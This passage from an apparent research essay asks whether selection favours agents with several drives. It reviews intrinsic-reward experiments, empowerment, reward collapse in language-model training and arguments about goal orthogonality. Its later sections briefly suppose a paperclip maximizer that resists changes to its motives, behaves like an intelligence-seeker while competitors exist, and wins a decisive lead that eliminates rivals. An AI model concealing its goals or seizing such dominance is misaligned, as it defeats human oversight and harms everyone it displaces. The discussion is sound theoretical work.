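- With both, accuracy stayed between 65 and 73 percent until step 200, then fell from 56.6 to 1.1 percent between steps 240 and 260.

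Each reward made the other harder to exploit, because short, confident templates don't guarantee agreement and long, rambling responses that agree earn little reward for confidence. To prevent the later collapse, the researchers added a penalty on changes to the 2 percent of tokens most responsible for falling entropy. With it, the model still had 88.9 percent of its peak accuracy at step 340. This penalty limits how fast the model changes without adding a new goal.

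Self-certainty failed as a reward at all three sizes of Qwen2.5. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, fell to zero by step 100, sooner than the smaller ones. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact timing may not be reliable.

This is the most direct comparison of one reward with two in language models, and the two together clearly lasted longer. But a single reward for correct answers did better than either mixture on the mathematics tests. At step 160 it scored 74.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 69.5 percent for the two rewards and 68.3 percent with the penalty added. It also finished at 97.7 percent of its peak. The second reward was useful because the first was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted, but neither was as good as measuring it directly.

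## Does success in reward design show that selection favours several drives?

The experiments leave little doubt that an added reward can help a learner. Getting from there to a claim about selection takes several more steps, and people who make the argument rarely spell them out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When rewards are sparse or shifting, a learner with added reward terms scores higher on the evaluation objective than the same learner with the task reward alone.
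2. An outer search that selects for the evaluation objective will therefore find such terms and keep them.
3. An agent that learns from those terms comes to pursue what they pay for, even where this no longer serves the evaluation objective.
4. Further selection, with stronger learners and in new environments, leaves these drives in place.
5. Optimization pressure therefore tends to produce agents with several drives.

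The argument supports its conclusion only if all four steps are true. If each step has an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four are true is only about 41 percent. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Nearly all the experiments bear on the first step, that added terms help, and few test the others.

### Why selection might reward more than success

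Singh and colleagues argue that evolution favours rewards for useful intermediate steps, such as opening boxes that may contain food, and that no animal is rewarded for fitness itself. Sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it, so extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ in degree. If that is right, the alternative to several drives for predictors of fitness was a single drive for one such predictor, not a drive for descendants.

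Singh and colleagues accept that a good learner could work out from fitness alone which intermediates matter, given a stable world, enough time and a learning method that is sure to converge. Speed still matters, because fitness depends on the whole life, including the time spent learning. Suppose two animals live for 10,000 steps and both end up eating once every ten steps. If one learns to do this after 1,000 steps and the other after 5,000, the first eats about 900 meals and the second about 500.

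In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell bases a similar argument on the length of a human life. He estimates that people reproduce on the order of 10¹¹ neural clock cycles after birth, which is about 30 years if a cycle lasts a hundredth of a second. A reward that far away would keep half its weight only if the discount per cycle were about seven parts in a trillion. Cannell concludes that a brain can't plan explicitly for descendants and needs a nearer target that is useful for almost any distant goal.

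His candidate is empowerment, from which he derives the desires for power, knowledge, status and fun. On this view, curiosity follows because an agent in a complex world must learn to predict the results of its actions before it can find states that give it more control.

This supports a drive for something other than fitness, but not necessarily several drives. Cannell uses empowerment, or keeping one's options open, to explain most of human motivation, with sexual attraction and the empathy that binds families and allies as the main exceptions. An animal driven only by empowerment might never mate, so even if one general drive could explain most behaviour, natural selection would need to add something for reproduction.

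Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, make a more direct case for several drives. They treat each human goal as a proxy for fitness. A proxy is an approximate measure of a target, and pursuing it too hard can damage the target. The brain's hypothalamus has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues compare another brain region, the striatum, to a parliament that decides between competing goals. They argue that these goals track fitness better in balance than when one of them takes over, as in addiction.

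Their commentary contains no formal model, but a simple calculation shows how several proxies could help. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 options whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each proxy adds an independent error of the same size, and the agent picks the option that looks best:

| What the agent uses to choose | Average true value of its choice |
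|---|---|
| One proxy | 2.3 |
| The average of four proxies | 2.9 |
| The true value | 3.2 |

Four proxies do better than one because their errors partly cancel. If they all made the same errors, the agent would gain nothing from having four. The true value is still the best guide. In the mathematics tests of Joarder and colleagues, two imperfect rewards outlasted either one alone but did worse than a reward for correct answers. Several proxies are therefore most useful when the outer search can't give the learner a direct measure of success.

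Some of the other examples from Kurth-Nelson and colleagues concern variety among agents. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that always plays rock loses to a newcomer that plays paper, which loses to scissors. A uniform population can cycle through these moves without improving, while a varied one forces its members to find better strategies. But each member could still have only one goal. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also recommend that AI systems with different objectives exist side by side, but each of those systems could likewise have only one objective.

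### Why a single reward might be enough

By contrast, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose in *Reward is enough* (2021) that an agent can acquire the abilities associated with intelligence by maximizing a single reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that maximizes food has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead potential thieves. It doesn't need a separate reward for perception, memory or social skill.

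Singh also worked on the foraging experiments, and the two positions are compatible if "reward" refers to a different level in each. If it means reproductive success over many generations, humans are already an example of what a single objective can produce, however many drives they have. If it means the signal an animal learns from during its life, the proposal is much bolder. Limited learners in the foraging worlds did badly with a reward for food alone, although those with better memory or planning did not.

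Means-end reasoning can also make a separate drive unnecessary. A traveller who finds maps boring will still study one before crossing a desert. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its task can gather information, acquire resources and keep its options open because it expects to need them later. Cannell's own premise supports this reply, because if nearly every long-term goal requires the same intermediate steps, an agent that understands this can take them without a special reward for each.

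But an agent has to know something about the world before it can reason this way. A newborn child can't work out that learning to speak will help it earn a living. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the same problem for artificial agents and contrasts them with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which considers every computable environment and plans through all possible futures. Like a Bayes-adaptive agent, AIXI needs no separate mechanism for exploration. But no real computer can run it, so a practical agent may get stuck in a poor part of its world unless something makes it seek varied experience.

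Curiosity could therefore be essential for building a capable agent even if the finished agent could do without it. Anyone arguing for lasting drives has to explain why a bonus would remain useful once the agent knows enough to judge which discoveries are worth the effort.

### What the search was allowed to change

The argument that selection will keep added reward terms because they help assumes that selection resembles the searches in these experiments. Most of those searches had narrow limits. For example, the outer search of Singh and colleagues changed only the reward, so it could compensate for weaknesses in the agent's memory or planning only by changing the reward.

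Natural selection can change the whole agent. It could help an animal find hidden food by giving it a taste for unfamiliar places, a better memory or more accurate expectations about where food is likely to be. Which of these it favours depends on what variations arise and the drawbacks of each. A taste for novelty may have much smaller drawbacks than a larger brain, but we can't establish that from an experiment that varies only the reward.

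People also decided which rewards the search could find. Singh and colleagues used their experience with the boxes world to choose which reward values to test. In the worm world, they included a recency bonus in the search because they expected systematic exploration to help. Rewards with the bonus did best, which shows that they had correctly identified something the learner lacked, but not how often an unguided search would find the same solution. In Capture the Flag, the limits were stricter, because the search could shrink a reward term but never remove it.

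Tuning can exaggerate the benefit. For the learned bonus on Atari games, the researchers reported the best of 24 settings for each game. If all 24 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best would still score about 195 points above the average.

There is probably also a publication bias. Researchers who try a bonus and see no improvement may move on without writing up the failure. If 20 useless bonuses each had a 5 percent chance of looking successful by luck, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did, and that one would be the most likely to become a paper. The size of this bias is hard to estimate because abandoned experiments leave little trace. It also affects the evidence for doing without bonuses, since a failed attempt to make an agent explore without one is no easier to publish.

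Because of these problems, the number of successful papers is not a reliable measure of how often extra rewards help. Researchers chose the tasks, reward terms and settings, often because they expected the bonus to work there. The problems don't disprove the large effects in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where independent researchers also found that bonuses helped.

### From a reward term to a drive

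Even a reward that a fair search selects may not create a matching drive. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, which doesn't necessarily make the agent want the reward. A bonus for entering unfamiliar rooms might produce a general liking for novelty, a habit of opening doors, or just a good map that the agent uses to score points.

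*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, applies this idea to people. Evolution selected their ancestors for reproductive success, but people use birth control, build monasteries and care about abstract mathematics.

An agent can therefore have fewer drives than reward terms, or more. UNREAL learned from hundreds of side rewards, but it acted on a policy trained only for the task. One reward could also leave an agent with several drives. If an agent earns points only for winning a game, and always picks up a flag and reaches home before winning, it might come to value both events. It might then keep pursuing them after the rules changed and they no longer led to a win.

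The argument from biology is also weaker if a single reward can produce several drives. Finding several drives in an animal then doesn't show that its ancestors had a mixed reward that beat a simpler one, because the drives could be side effects of how the animal learns.

Animals provide better evidence of real drives than most artificial agents. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats sometimes prefer exploring to eating and will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space. Monkeys will repeatedly press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The rats' behaviour is especially informative because they postpone food and accept pain to explore.

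Researchers could measure the strength of an artificial agent's drive in a similar way. After removing the bonus, they could offer the trained agent a choice between a set number of points and an unfamiliar room that contains none. The number of points it gives up to enter the room would measure how much it still values novelty. An agent trained without the bonus would serve as a control, because either agent might enter the room by mistake. The trained agent would also need enough experience to have learned that such rooms contain no points, because otherwise it might enter to look for them.

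### Whether the drives would last

A drive can spread under selection and later disappear. Suppose that agents with a curiosity drive multiply 5 percent faster per generation than others while their world is new, and 1 percent slower once it is familiar. If the two groups start at equal size, the curious agents will outnumber the others by about 130 to 1 after 100 generations. If the world then becomes familiar, they will lose that lead after about 485 more generations. An experiment that stopped at generation 100 would be misleading about where selection was heading.

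Most reward searches run under one set of conditions and stop once they find the best reward. The few tests under changed conditions give reason for caution. For example, when Metoyer's agents gained an action that reset their needs, the reward that had helped them became a disadvantage. Repeating the outer search after such a change would show whether selection repairs the extra terms or removes them.

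Cannell describes a similar weakness in the original measure of empowerment, which depends on how much an agent's actions influence its own observations. In a text world, an agent could nearly maximize that influence by running a command that repeats whatever it types, and in a three-dimensional world, a mirror would have a similar effect. A weak learner might never discover this, while a stronger one could spend all its time in front of the mirror. Cannell proposes measuring the agent's influence on the state of the world instead. Selection might likewise replace a crude drive with a better one, in which case the crude drive wouldn't be stable even if some form of empowerment remained useful.

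Cannell offers human history as evidence that drives can keep working after a large change in circumstances. Human culture has changed far faster than human genes, yet humans have become one of the most successful species by evolutionary standards. This suggests that human drives still served reproduction in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. But we can't tell from this success which drives were responsible, and the few hundred generations since farming began may be too few for selection to have removed drives that no longer help.

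*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues more broadly against the idea that a highly intelligent, self-improving system would keep whatever narrow goal its training happened to give it, such as making paperclips. The essay accepts that such a mind could exist, but argues that it would be at a disadvantage. As its understanding of the world changed, it would have to keep translating the human concept of a paperclip into new terms. It would also have to resist changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable. Competitors that valued intelligence itself wouldn't have to do either.

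On this view, means gradually turn into ends, and intelligence is the means that improves all the others. Singh and colleagues describe the same process for useful intermediates, but according to the essay, it should lead towards one dominant goal. If narrow goals are a disadvantage, separate drives for food, novelty and warmth may be a disadvantage too. The essay therefore supports the idea that selection creates new drives, but gives a reason to doubt that it keeps many of them.

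However, an agent that values intelligence can have other goals too. A doctor who wants to cure a disease has reason to keep learning until there is a cure, and could also enjoy learning for its own sake. An agent could likewise have several goals that all benefit from greater intelligence. Even a paperclip maximizer could put off making paperclips while it had competitors, and during that time it might behave almost exactly like an agent that valued only intelligence.

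The essay responds to this last point by arguing that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and unexpected change, and that an agent which values intelligence directly should do better. But a direct drive can also be a disadvantage. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake may keep learning when further knowledge isn't worth the effort, while one that learns only as a means to something else can stop. Agents with permanent curiosity bonuses lost reward for much the same reason in the search for a hidden goal.

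Selection also might not always favour greater intelligence. One reader replied to the essay that ants are very successful because they fit their environments well. Large numbers of simple agents that copied themselves using few resources and changed quickly might outcompete a few very intelligent ones. The simple agents might need few drives, or none that resemble curiosity.

Selection could also end before it had removed a goal that puts a system at a disadvantage. A system with a narrow goal might gain a decisive lead and eliminate all competition, which the essay treats as the strongest objection to its case. It answers that the winner would still need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. But the winner could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Without competitors, it could keep whatever drives it had, including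 ones that had played no part in its victory.

### What each side predicts for stronger learners

The two main positions lead to different predictions, provided that researchers control how hard the task is:

| Test | If several drives have a lasting advantage | If added rewards compensate for weak learners |
|---|---|---|
| Give a stronger learner the same task | The best mixed reward still helps | The benefit eventually disappears |
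| Make the task harder as the learner improves | The mixed reward still helps | It may still help |
| Let the search change memory and planning as well as reward | It keeps several reward terms | It often improves the learner and drops the extra terms |
| Repeat the selection when exploring is costly and teaches nothing useful | Agents that still explore remain competitive | Selection removes the urge to explore |

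Harder benchmarks alone can't settle the dispute, because both sides can explain why a stronger learner still needs help with a harder task. Holding the task fixed while varying the learner's strength is more informative. When Sorg and colleagues did this, the benefit of an internal reward first rose with planning depth and then disappeared. A single comparison between a weak learner and a slightly stronger one could therefore show the benefit either growing or shrinking.

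Cannell also describes an experiment in which Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an assistant with a reward for preserving another agent's choices, without information about that agent's goal. With a short planning horizon, the assistant blocked the way into a tunnel because the other agent would have few options inside, even though the tunnel led to a large reward. With a longer horizon, the assistant got out of the way. Here too, the drive to keep options open became more useful as planning improved, which the simplest version of the compensation view would not predict.

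*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists results that would count against its position. One is that increasingly capable models keep their exact training goals through major changes in how they understand the world. Another is that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence. Similarly, it would count against the claim about several drives if a search dropped extra reward terms as its learners improved, even though there was no penalty for keeping them.
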